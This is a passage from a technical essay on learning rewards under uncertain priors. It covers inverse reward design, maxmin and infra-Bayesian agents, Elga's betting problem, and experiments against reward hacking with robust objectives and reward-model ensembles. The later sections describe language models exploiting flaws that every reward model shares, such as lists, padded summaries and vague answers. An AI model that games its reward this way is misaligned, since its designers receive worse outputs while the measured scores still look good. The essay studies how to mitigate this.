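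The same reasoning applies to inverse reward design. Its model of the designer gives every designed reward a positive probability whatever she intends, provided the weights are bounded. A near-ignorant robot would therefore learn nothing about the range of possible weights for grass, even though the training maps contained grass. Suppose the designer either likes or dislikes each terrain, and the designed reward is 50 times as likely if she dislikes grass as if she likes it. The designed reward is equally likely whether she likes or dislikes lava, since the training maps contained no lava.

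| Terrain | Probability of dislike before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1 to 99% | 34 to 99.98% |
| Grass | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| Lava | 1 to 99% | 1 to 99% |

Removing the extreme priors solves the problem for grass. Two more independent pieces of equally strong evidence would raise the lower end of its range to 99.9 per cent. But the range for lava doesn't change, however carefully the designer chooses the set of priors.

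### A reward and its negative

Behaviour may be uninformative even about terrain the robot has watched the designer cross many times. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation of a known environment and wants to infer her reward function. People plan imperfectly, so the observer also has to infer her planner, the rule that turns her reward function into behaviour.

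Any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner. The simplest proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. More troublingly, suppose that a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ explain what she does. Define the reversed planner $-p$ as the one that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R),$$

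so the reversed pair explains the behaviour equally well. If she walks round lava, she may dislike it and plan competently, or like it and plan perversely. Watching her in more environments doesn't help, because both explanations make the same prediction everywhere.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either, since reversing both parts takes only a couple of minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the two pairs are almost equally complex, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes each, in any programming language that can express such reversals briefly. They also argue that the simplest explanations of human behaviour are degenerate, such as one in which a person wants nothing and acts as she does anyway.

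Inverse reward design avoids the reversal by assuming that the designer's skill $\beta$ is positive. In its model, the probability of a designed reward depends on $\beta$ and the intended weights $w$ only through their product $\beta w$. Changing the sign of both leaves every prediction the same, so without that assumption the model could not distinguish liking from disliking.

A robot that keeps both signs in its set has little basis for choosing. Let $A(\pi)$ be the advantage of a policy $\pi$ over a reference policy under $R$. Under $-R$ it is $-A(\pi)$, so the worst case is

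$$\min\{A(\pi),\,-A(\pi)\}=-|A(\pi)|.$$

This is never positive, and the reference policy scores zero, so the maxmin rule never gives the robot a reason to depart from its reference policy, whichever policy that is.

The other rules do no better. Suppose that under $R$ lava is harmless, so the shortcut is worth 3 more than the safe route. The robot minimises its largest regret by tossing a coin to choose between them, which leaves it with a regret of 1.5 either way. This matches a general bound that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, which says that every policy has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function. Every route is E-admissible, including the 9-step detour, because the negative reward function makes each step a benefit.

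A weak assumption breaks this symmetry. If every prior in the set gives the reversed explanation a probability of at most $q$, and $q$ is below one half, then every mean reward is a positive multiple of $R$, and the robot can plan as if $R$ were true. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't come from observation alone. Few people would object to assuming that designers are more often competent than perverse, but this assumption covers only exact reversals. The observer needs more detailed assumptions to separate a person's ordinary mistakes from her preferences.

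### Feasible rewards from imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make such an assumption explicit. They suppose that several people demonstrate a task, none of them perfectly, and that someone can state an upper limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible policy. The feasible set contains every reward function $r$ that respects all these limits:

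$$\max_\pi V^\pi(r)-V^{\pi_k}(r)\le\varepsilon_k\quad\text{for every } k,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy of demonstrator $k$ and $V^\pi(r)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under $r$.

In the lava example, suppose one demonstrator takes the safe route and does at most 1 worse than the better route would. The shortcut is then at most 1 better, so $3+w\le1$ and the lava weight is at most $-2$. If another demonstrator takes the shortcut and also does at most 1 worse, the weight is at least $-4$. The two demonstrations together place the weight between $-4$ and $-2$, even though at least one demonstrator took the worse route unless the routes are equally good.

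A demonstrator who walks round lava provides only an upper bound on lava's reward, which a maxmin robot does not use. However many such demonstrations the robot watches, its worst case for lava stays where the designer set it. The robot can learn that lava is tolerable only by watching someone cross it. Demonstrations in places without lava provide neither an upper nor a lower bound on lava's reward.

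Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is small enough compared with how often they visit state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator covered. The condition uses non-negative rewards that sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. If earlier demonstrators covered 40 pairs and the new one spends 20 per cent of their time on others, a limit below $0.2/40=0.005$ is enough. Kim and colleagues also prove that demonstrators with complementary knowledge can identify suitable rewards even if none of them is close to optimal.

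The experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The shortfall is how far the truly optimal policy fell below the best achievable score under the recovered reward function. It averaged 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. For a standard method that fits a single reward function to all the demonstrations, the shortfall barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550.

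In a second test, a small language model learned from five demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores favoured a correct answer over a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The standard method averaged 32 per cent, worse than guessing. These results show that combining limits can recover information that pooling the data loses. But the demonstrators were simulated, and in practice someone has to supply the limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the intended reward, and later demonstrations cannot restore it.

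The feasible set is also never small enough to determine a choice by itself, because it always includes a reward function that gives everything the same value and so makes every demonstrator optimal. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest penalising rewards that make undemonstrated actions look optimal. If nobody demonstrated crossing lava, this penalty is another pessimistic default. Kim and colleagues then select the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy, whereas Lazzati and Metelli average over the feasible rewards.

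### What the designer's answers add

The designer can also supply constraints by comparing policies. Kim and colleagues allow for statements that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a given amount, and the robot can ask the designer for statements of the same form. If she says that the shortcut across lava is better than the safe route by at least 1, then $3+w\ge1$, so the lava weight $w$ is at least $-2$. This one answer is enough to make a maxmin robot cross, which no amount of lava-free training could do. The robot can use regret to decide which comparison to ask about.

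The robot can learn from an answer of this kind even if its set contains every possible prior, because the answer rules out some weights entirely. This is the exception in Piatti and colleagues' theorem, under which a near-ignorant agent learns only from evidence that would be impossible if some hypothesis were true. But the robot is then treating the designer as infallible, and if she misunderstands the question, the robot permanently rules out the true weight.

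Suppose instead that the robot asks whether lava is harmful, and she gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. Each reply of "harmless" divides the odds of harm by 19. If the probability of harm initially ranges up to 99 per cent, three such replies bring the upper end down to 1.4 per cent, and the robot crosses. This assumes her errors are independent, so repeating the same question wouldn't work. If the range initially extends to 99.99 per cent, the robot needs five replies, only two more. But if the range extends all the way to 100 per cent, no number of fallible answers will lower the upper end, and the robot won't cross.

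## Whether an agent with a set of priors chooses consistently

An agent that makes a series of choices can waste reward even if each choice looks sensible on its own. Elga (2010) argued in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that no acceptable decision rule prevents this for an agent with a set of priors. He concluded that perfectly rational agents have exact probabilities.

### Two bets that guarantee a profit

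Elga's agent cares only about money, and its probability for some claim $H$, such as rain tomorrow, ranges from 10 to 80 per cent. Someone offers it bet A, which loses \$10 if $H$ is true and wins \$15 if $H$ is false. As soon as the agent decides, the same person offers bet B, which wins \$15 if $H$ is true and loses \$10 if $H$ is false. The agent knows about both bets in advance and learns nothing about $H$ between them. Taking both guarantees a profit of \$5, so refusing both is a mistake whatever the agent believes about $H$.

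An agent with a single prior can't make this mistake. It takes bet A if its probability for $H$ is below 60 per cent and bet B if it is above 40 per cent, so it always takes at least one. For the agent with the range, the expected value of bet A runs from $-\$5$ to $\$12.50$ and that of bet B from $-\$7.50$ to $\$10$. A rule that leaves such options unranked lets the agent refuse each bet, and therefore both.

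Elga considers several ways to avoid this problem. In one, the agent bets as if its probability were 45 per cent, the midpoint of its range, and so takes both bets. But then the most it would pay for a ticket worth \$100 if $H$ is true is exactly \$45. Elga finds it strange that the agent should have an exact price when its evidence is too vague to determine a probability.

Alternatively, acting could change the agent's beliefs. After refusing bet A, it would discard every probability below 60 per cent, and would then want bet B. Elga objects that, on this view, someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain, although she has learned nothing about the weather. Builes and colleagues allow an agent to narrow its range of probabilities without evidence, but this proposal requires the agent to do so.

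The agent could also plan to accept bet B when it refuses bet A, or treat the two refusals as irrational together although each is permissible alone. Elga replies to both proposals with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B has the same consequences for her whether she has refused bet A or was never offered it, so he sees no reason why she should be free to refuse bet B in only one of these situations.

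### Replies to Elga

Elga originally thought that the maxmin rule also allowed an agent to refuse both bets, but withdrew this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012). A maxmin agent that looks ahead knows that if it takes bet A, it will take bet B too, because the pair guarantees \$5 while bet A alone has an expected value as low as $-\$5$. If it refuses bet A, it will also refuse bet B and get nothing, so it takes both. The rule also gives the correct result in Sally's case, since its verdict on bet B is the same whether she refused bet A or was never offered it.

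Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that a maxmin agent takes at least one of Elga's bets, whatever range of probabilities it gives $H$. The proof assumes the agent is certain that it will later follow the same rule, have the same beliefs about $H$ and remember what it did. Even under those assumptions, an agent that uses E-admissibility or maximality can refuse both bets. It may refuse bet A by acting on a prior that is sure of $H$, then refuse bet B by acting on a prior that is sure $H$ is false.

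Some philosophers think these rules don't need to be changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Bradley and Steele that a good rule may permit an agent to refuse both bets, and adds that Elga's reasoning would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable. Moss explains people's conflicting reactions to the bets by comparing them with moral dilemmas. Elga admits that he has no further argument that refusing both is irrational. But a designer has a simpler reason to object, because a robot that refuses both bets gets less reward than it could have, whatever she wants.

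### Two errands and two lava cells

Suppose a robot's standing plan crosses one lava cell, and the lava weight $w$ lies between $-10$ and $10$. The robot can reroute around that cell for 1 extra step. On a later errand, it can cross a different lava cell to save 3 steps. The table shows its four possible plans, with steps counted relative to the standing plan.

| Offers accepted | Total reward | Worst case | Change from standing plan | Worst case of the change |
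|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $w$ | $-10$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Reroute only | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1-w$ | $-11$ |
| Later crossing only | $3+2w$ | $-17$ | $3+w$ | $-7$ |
| Both | $2+w$ | $-8$ | $2$ | $2$ |

If the robot judges each offer separately as a change from the standing plan, it refuses both, because their worst cases are $-11$ and $-7$. Yet accepting both would save 2 steps and leave the amount of lava unchanged. The robot refuses the first offer in case lava is very good and the second in case lava is very bad, although $w$ can't be both. Lower expectations are not additive, so the worst case of the combined change is $2$ even though the worst cases of the two separate changes total $-18$.

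The robot avoids the mistake if it compares whole plans. If it judges them by total reward, it accepts only the reroute, which guarantees $-1$. No other plan dominates this one, since accepting both offers is better only if $w$ is above $-3$. If the robot judges plans by the change from the standing plan, it accepts both offers. The choice of reference point still matters, but neither choice makes the robot pick a plan that another plan beats for every $w$. A robot that minimises its largest regret over whole plans also accepts both offers, with a largest regret of 11.

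Comparing whole plans helps the more permissive rules too. Accepting both offers is always better than refusing both by 2, so refusing both is not best under any prior, and E-admissibility excludes it. But the robot then has to pick one of the remaining plans and keep to it, because if it chose again at each step, it could still end up refusing both.

The robot also has to know which offers are coming. If bet B comes as a surprise, a maxmin agent refuses bet A and then bet B, whereas an agent with a single prior takes at least one even if it doesn't know B is coming. This is an advantage of a single prior for a robot that will meet situations nobody planned for.

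### Evidence that widens the range

In these examples, the agent learns nothing between its choices. When it does learn something, its range of probabilities may widen whatever the evidence turns out to be. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2022) defines this effect, called dilation, as follows: an experiment dilates a claim if every possible result lowers the claim's lowest probability and raises its highest.

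Suppose the chance that lava is bad is exactly one half. The robot finds a note that labels the lava "good" or "bad". Whichever the lava really is, the label is correct with probability $c$, and the robot knows only that $c$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{“bad”})=\frac{\tfrac12c}{\tfrac12c+\tfrac12(1-c)}=c,\qquad P(\text{bad}\mid\text{“good”})=1-c .$$

After either label, the chance that lava is bad ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.

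The philosopher Roger White considers dilation a sign that something is wrong with sets of priors. The robot knows that it will have the wide range once it reads the note, so it seems it should already have that range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the range leaves out part of the robot's beliefs. If $c=0.9$, the chance that lava is bad rises to 0.9 after one label and falls to 0.1 after the other, and these average to one half, as they do for every other value of $c$. Under each prior, the current probability therefore already equals the probability expected after reading the note, and only the range for the whole set is the same after either label.

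Stewart and Nielsen show that dilation need not increase disagreement overall. They measure the disagreement between two priors by the largest difference in the probabilities the priors give to any one event. In the lava example, the largest disagreement in the set is 0.8 before the robot reads the note, and it concerns whether the label is correct. Afterwards it is still 0.8, but it concerns whether the lava is bad, which determines the robot's route.

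Two priors can also move further apart whatever the result, which Stewart and Nielsen call distention, even when the experiment dilates no single claim. In another of their examples, two priors differ by at most 0.1 before the experiment and by 0.17 or 0.11 afterwards, depending on the result.

### Whether to refuse free information

Suppose lava has a weight of $-10$ if it is bad and $10$ if it is good. Before the robot reads the note, the mean weight is zero, so the shortcut is worth $-5$ and the robot crosses. After the robot reads either label, the chance that lava is bad could be as high as 0.9, which would make the shortcut worth $-13$, so a maxmin robot goes round and gets $-8$. A robot that foresees this would give up as much as 3 units of reward to avoid reading a free note, like the agent in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's urn example that pays to stay ignorant.

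The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with a single prior never has a reason to do this. If the evidence will be one of $E_1,E_2,\dots$ and $u(a)$ is the reward from action $a$, then

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid E_k]\ \ge\ \max_a\sum_k P(E_k)\,E[u(a)\mid E_k].$$

The left-hand side is the value of looking before choosing, and the right-hand side is the value of choosing at once. An agent that looks first can pick the best action for each result instead of using the same action for all of them. For example, a robot certain that $c=0.9$ would increase its expected reward from $-5$ to $-2.5$ by reading the note.

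Every prior in the maxmin robot's set therefore implies that the note is useful or harmless, yet the robot pays to avoid it. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain this by comparing the set to a committee. Each member would welcome the information if she alone could decide how to use it. But she knows that the committee will follow the maxmin rule, so she would rather the committee didn't have the information.

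They recommend maximality instead. Under that rule, both routes are permissible after either label, so the robot can't predict which it will take. If $c=0.9$, reading the note is worth between $-10.5$ and $-2.5$, depending on how the robot responds, while not reading it is worth $-5$. Neither option is clearly better, so reading the note is permissible.

Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires an agent to avoid free information. For any prior in the set, the agent's possible later choices include the ones that are best under that prior, and by Good's theorem those are at least as good as choosing immediately. Maximality does sometimes permit an agent to pay to avoid information, and they argue that no plausible rule for sets of priors can do better. The result is modest because a designer wants a robot that reads free information and uses it well, and a rule that only permits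 reading it doesn't guarantee that the robot will do either.

### The price of consistency

Before the maxmin robot reads the note, its best plan is to cross regardless of the label. This plan is worth $-5$ under every prior. The robot gives up reward to avoid the note only because it expects to abandon the plan once it has read the note.

The most direct remedy is to commit to the plan. Ye argues in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that more free evidence is never worse than less for an agent that is certain to follow whichever available plan was best in advance. Extra evidence adds to the plans the agent can follow and removes none. Chandler points out that an agent may not be able to bind itself to a plan, but a designer can often bind the agent by computing a policy once and having the robot execute it.

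In exchange, the robot sometimes acts against its current evaluation. After receiving the label "bad", it crosses the lava even though going around it now has the better worst case. The plan also covers only situations that someone foresaw, a serious limitation when the problem is terrain the designer never considered.

Another remedy is to change the set of priors so that the robot never wants to abandon its plan. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) credits Sarin and Wakker, and Epstein and Schneider, with showing that a maxmin agent chooses consistently over time exactly when its set of priors is "rectangular". Roughly, a set is rectangular if combining the probabilities of the evidence from one prior with the beliefs after each possible result from any others always gives a prior that is already in the set. Grand-Clément describes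 the corresponding condition for robust planning, also called rectangularity.

The robot's set isn't rectangular, because the same $c$ applies to both labels. To make it rectangular, the designer has to add priors such as one under which lava has a 0.9 chance of being bad after either label. Under that prior, the chance before reading the note is also 0.9, so the robot's initial range widens from exactly one half to between 0.1 and 0.9, as White's argument requires. The robot now goes round from the start and has no reason to avoid the note. But its guaranteed expected reward has fallen from $-5$ to $-8$, and its priors no longer reflect the one thing it knew about the lava, that it had a one-half chance of being bad.

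Bastianello and colleagues describe this procedure as adding experts to a group until their opinions form the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. This set depends on what evidence the agent expects, so a robot that hears about a second note may have to widen its set again.

The infra-Bayesian update keeps the original set and records, for each prior, the reward expected in the branches the evidence has ruled out. After the label "bad", crossing is still worth $-5$ in the worst case. Going round is worth $-10.5$, because if the labels are usually wrong, the robot would probably have crossed bad lava after the other label. The robot therefore keeps to its plan and can read the note safely. But its choice depends partly on what it would have earned after the other label, which it can no longer affect, so Elga's question about Sally applies too.

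An agent that leaves options unranked can keep its plan unless every prior favours a change. In *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium*, Zierhut (2019) finds that traders with incomplete preferences stick to their trading plans if they update prior by prior. A robot that follows this rule would cross the lava as planned, because every prior favours crossing until it reads the note, and the priors disagree afterwards. But the same rule makes it refuse both offers in the two-errand example if it considers them separately.

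Zierhut also examines maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the priors that gave the evidence the highest probability. In his model, this rule stops new information from creating ambiguity. It wouldn't help with the note, because every value of $c$ gives each label a probability of one half, so the robot would keep them all.

No evidence arrives between Elga's bets, so neither a rectangular set nor the infra-Bayesian update changes their outcome. An agent with a set of priors has to compare whole plans in this case anyway. After that, committing to the best plan, or using the infra-Bayesian update to carry it out, seems to me better than adding priors that contradict what the agent knows.

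## What worst-case agents gain and lose in experiments

A worst-case agent gives up reward whenever the danger it guards against is absent. The Lavaland experiments couldn't measure this loss because their unfamiliar terrain was always bad. Later experiments measure it, and they compare worst-case agents with stronger baselines than a robot that maximizes its designed reward as written.

### Mixing the average with the tail

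Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik proposed a compromise in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020). Their agent infers a posterior over reward functions from demonstrations. They argued that planning for the average reward can be reckless, while planning against an adversary can make an agent too timid to be useful. Their agent therefore maximises a mixture:

$$\lambda\,E[Z_\pi]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_\pi).$$

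Here $Z_\pi$ is the uncertain reward of the policy, and the second term is the tail average described earlier, taken over the worst $\alpha$-fraction of outcomes. Suppose lava has a 2 per cent chance of having weight $-100$, and $\alpha=1/2$. The shortcut is worth $-7$ on average and $-9$ in the tail, while the safe route is worth $-8$ on both measures. The robot therefore takes the shortcut when $\lambda$ is above one half.

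In their experiments, the mixture performed better than methods that used only the average or only an adversary. But if the demonstrations contain no lava, the tail of the distribution over lava's reward comes entirely from the prior. The designer also has to choose $\lambda$ and $\alpha$.

### Training against every correlated reward

The method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* needs no prior over rewards. As described earlier, its agent plans against every reward function with correlation $r$ to the designed reward across the situations a reference policy visits. After rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1 in those situations, every such reward function has the form

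$$R=r\tilde R+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;U,$$

where $\tilde R$ is the designed reward and $U$ is any function with mean 0 and variance 1 that is uncorrelated with $\tilde R$. The adversary controls only $U$. It does the most damage by making $U$ low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy does, so the damage depends on how far the two policies differ. This gives the objective already described, the designed reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Relative to the designed reward, the penalty has a weight of $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, which is 3.2 when $r=0.3$ and 0.48 when $r=0.9$.

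The worst case is unbounded in states the reference policy never visits, so in theory the agent stays out of them. In practice, a neural network estimates how much more often the agent visits each state than the reference policy does, and a poorly trained network fails to detect some of the states the reference policy never visits. The researchers therefore leave these states out of their main worst-case figures and report separately how often each agent enters them.

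They tested the method in five environments, each with a known flaw in its designed reward.

| Environment | Designed reward | Intended reward | $r$ used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: cars merge onto a highway | speed, gentle acceleration, space between cars | commute time instead of speed | 0.3 |
| Pandemic: a government sets lockdown levels | infections, strictness and stability of lockdown | the same, plus political cost | 0.7 |
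| Glucose: a device gives insulin to a simulated patient | cost to the patient | health risk | 0.9 |
| Tomato: an agent waters plants on a grid | plants watered, plus a large bonus at a sprinkler | plants watered | 0.4 |
| RLHF: a language model answers questions | score from a model with 70 million parameters | score from a model with 8 billion | 0.4 |

The main comparison was with ORPO, an earlier method by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues that also penalises departures from the reference policy but doesn't optimise the exact worst case. Training used only the designed reward. In the results below, the reference policy scores zero.

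| Environment | Intended reward, ORPO | Intended reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| RLHF | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min agent had a better worst case than ORPO in every environment, and the gap was enormous in Traffic and Pandemic. Some of the improvement came from training the estimating network for longer, but ORPO with the same extra training still had a worst case of $-13{,}500$ in Traffic. The max-min agent earned less of the intended reward than ORPO in three environments and more in two. The comparison on intended reward favours ORPO, because the researchers used that reward to choose ORPO's settings, which nobody could do in practice.

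The max-min agent also did well when the reward wasn't the worst possible. The researchers sampled 1,000 weightings of the intended reward's features in Traffic and Pandemic. Over a wide range of correlations, the max-min agent had the highest average reward and the lowest variance.

The method reduced the possible damage but didn't guarantee an improvement, because every agent in the table has a worst-case score below zero. The reference policy scores exactly zero under every reward function in the set, so an agent that copied it would have a better worst case than any of them. A true maxmin policy could never score below zero either, so training didn't find one.

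Counting states that the reference policy never visited can also change the ranking. With those states excluded, ORPO with extra training had a worst case of $-1.09$ in Tomato, better than the max-min agent's $-1.37$. But it spent about 31 millionths of its time in the unvisited states, compared with 10 millionths for the max-min agent. The max-min agent therefore ranks higher only if an unvisited state could be worth less than about $-13{,}500$, and judging whether that is plausible is the same difficulty as in the lava problem.

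### How much depends on the correlation

Nobody knew the right value of $r$ for these environments. The researchers trained an agent at each of nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and generally kept the one with the best worst-case return. This procedure doesn't use the intended reward, and the agents it selected all beat the reference policy under that reward, which is a real point in its favour. (In Tomato, an $r$ of 0.2 had a better worst-case figure than the 0.4 they used, but the agent trained at 0.4 spent far less time in unvisited states.)

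The max-min agent's performance depended strongly on the choice of $r$. In Traffic, it earned more of the intended reward than the reference policy only when $r$ was 0.3 or 0.4. At the other seven values, training made traffic worse. Across the four environments with published results for all nine values, the agent beat the reference policy in 13 of 36 cases.

The researchers suggest that designers who know nothing about $r$ start with a moderate value, since 0.3 and 0.4 worked well in tests in Tomato and Traffic. Their results for Pandemic and Glucose don't support this advice, because at both values the agent did worse than the reference policy under the intended reward in each environment.

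A smaller $r$ isn't necessarily safer, either. At $r=0.1$ the agent did worse than the reference policy in all four environments, even though a smaller $r$ enlarges the set of rewards and so should keep the agent closer to the reference policy. This couldn't have happened if the set had contained the intended reward and training had found the true maxmin policy. The negative worst-case scores suggest that training was at least part of the problem.

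### An infra-Bayesian agent and a trap

Aryal and colleagues compared their infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian ones in two bandit experiments. In the first, described earlier, the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which has the higher guaranteed chance of paying out. It loses at most 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, while a Bayesian agent that is certain the first arm is better can lose 0.5.

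But that Bayesian agent has an extreme prior. A uniform prior over the allowed range gives the arms average chances of 0.5 and 0.6, so an agent with that prior also pulls the second arm, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that a bad prior can do harm, which most Bayesians already accept.

In the second, more informative experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe, or it may be risky, in which case the 0.7 arm sometimes loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which but none to whether the world is risky, so it assumes the worst about the risk. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky.

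| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior for risk | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior for risk | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior for risk | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian with the badly wrong prior keeps pulling the trapped arm until a catastrophe proves that the world is risky. Thompson sampling, which makes this agent's choices more random, hardly helps, since 64.5 per cent of runs still include a catastrophe. The Bayesian with the right prior matches the infra-Bayesian agent on every reported measure.

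The regrets imply that each run lasts 100 rounds and that each pull of the trapped arm has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. An agent that knows which arm has the higher ordinary reward, and assigns probability $q$ to the world being risky, values that arm at $0.7-10q$ per pull and the other at $0.3$. It therefore avoids the trap whenever $q$ is above 4 per cent. The Bayesian can do well in risky worlds with any prior above that threshold, even an inaccurate one. The experiment used one prior far above the threshold and one below it.

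By the same figures, if 1 world in 100 is risky, the infra-Bayesian agent loses about 40 in each of the 99 safe worlds and saves roughly 600 in the risky one, compared with the Bayesian who has the 1 per cent prior. Its average result is better than the Bayesian's only if more than about 6 per cent of worlds are risky. Whether to use the worst-case rule therefore depends on how common risky worlds are, even though the rule was meant to work without that information.

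The infra-Bayesian agent also depends on people's judgement, though about which risks to include in its set rather than how likely risk is. Aryal and colleagues gave it a set in which risky worlds were possible and the trap was always on the better-paying arm. Suppose they had also included worlds where the trap is on the other arm. The worst case would then be $-9.3$ per pull for the better-paying arm and $-9.7$ for the other. A maxmin agent that can randomise would at first pull each arm half the time, for a worst case of $-4.5$. It would therefore keep pulling the trapped arm in the risky worlds of the actual test, losing much of its protection there.

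### Ensembles of reward models

Language models usually learn from a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers. Training several reward models produces a set of candidate rewards. The language model can then learn from the lowest score that any of them gives each answer.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this rule in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for the designer, so the researchers could tell when higher scores from the ensemble no longer meant better answers. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. They compared the minimum score with the average and with the average minus a multiple of the variance.

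In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest combined score. When the comparisons were noisy, averaging the scores eventually led to worse answers as the number of candidates grew, but taking the minimum or using the variance penalty did not. All three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 75 per cent.

The protection was weaker when the language model was trained on the scores by reinforcement learning. Using the minimum score reduced the decline in quality, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

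Later in 2023, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached more negative conclusions in *Helping or Herding?*, using comparisons made by people. They found that taking the minimum score was worse overall than other ways of combining scores, though the differences were small. The plain average was usually the best method or close to it, but the minimum did slightly better with smaller reward models on one summarisation task.

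Eisenstein and colleagues also faced the zero-point problem that affects other maxmin planners. Comparisons between answers to the same question don't fix the level of a reward model's scores for that question. If one member of the ensemble happens to score every answer 5 points lower than the others do, it is probably always the minimum, and the other members have no effect. The researchers therefore added a training term that pulls the scores towards zero.

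How the ensemble members came to differ mattered more than how they were combined. On the summarisation task, the researchers used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with those from the original model. Summaries chosen by the largest single reward models won 85.3 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 87.3 per cent when the researchers averaged five reward models that shared their initial training, and 90 per cent when they averaged five with separate initial training.

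More recent work extends the approach. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum to a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for a reward model that outputs a probability distribution for each answer. The language model can then learn from a single effective reward, derived either by Bayesian averaging or by taking a worst case over nearby distributions.

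Computing time is another concern. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that need less of it, including some whose members share most of one network. But sharing that much seems likely to make the members' mistakes more alike.

### Errors that every member shares

Coste and colleagues point out that taking the minimum score protects against an overrated answer only if at least one member of the ensemble doesn't overrate it. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that every member overrated. After training on an ensemble's scores, a chat assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became short and left out numbers, because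 a vague summary contains less that could be false.

Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes a language model towards answers unlike any in the comparisons used to train the reward models, which then all extrapolate in the same wrong way. If none of the reward models has relevant data, their agreement is not evidence that an answer is good.

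Enlarging the ensemble doesn't remove errors that its members share. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved that a language model trained on the average of $n$ reward models from the same training process performs more like one trained on the process's average reward as $n$ grows. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Going from 5 members to 20 therefore halves the error due to chance, but the language model still learns any consistent bias in the process.

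The scores also cannot reveal an error that every ensemble member shares. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this simply in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose every member overrates long answers by 2 points. Their scores and disagreements are then the same as if long answers really were 2 points better. Only outside evidence about the answers can distinguish the two cases.

Afrin and Shihab also calculate how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. If $J$ equally reliable judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their scores reduces the error as much as averaging

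$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. Four of the judges they examined were worth about 1.5. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and even a hundred such judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be higher, because they measured the errors against another learned judge. Any error in that yardstick looks like an error that all four judges share.

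In a further test, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Selecting the answer with the highest minimum score gave a correct answer on 13 problems, and selecting by the average score gave 12. Using only the judge that had looked best beforehand gave 9. With so few successes, the difference between the minimum and the average is not meaningful, but both fell far short of the 44 problems on which a perfect judge would have found a correct answer.

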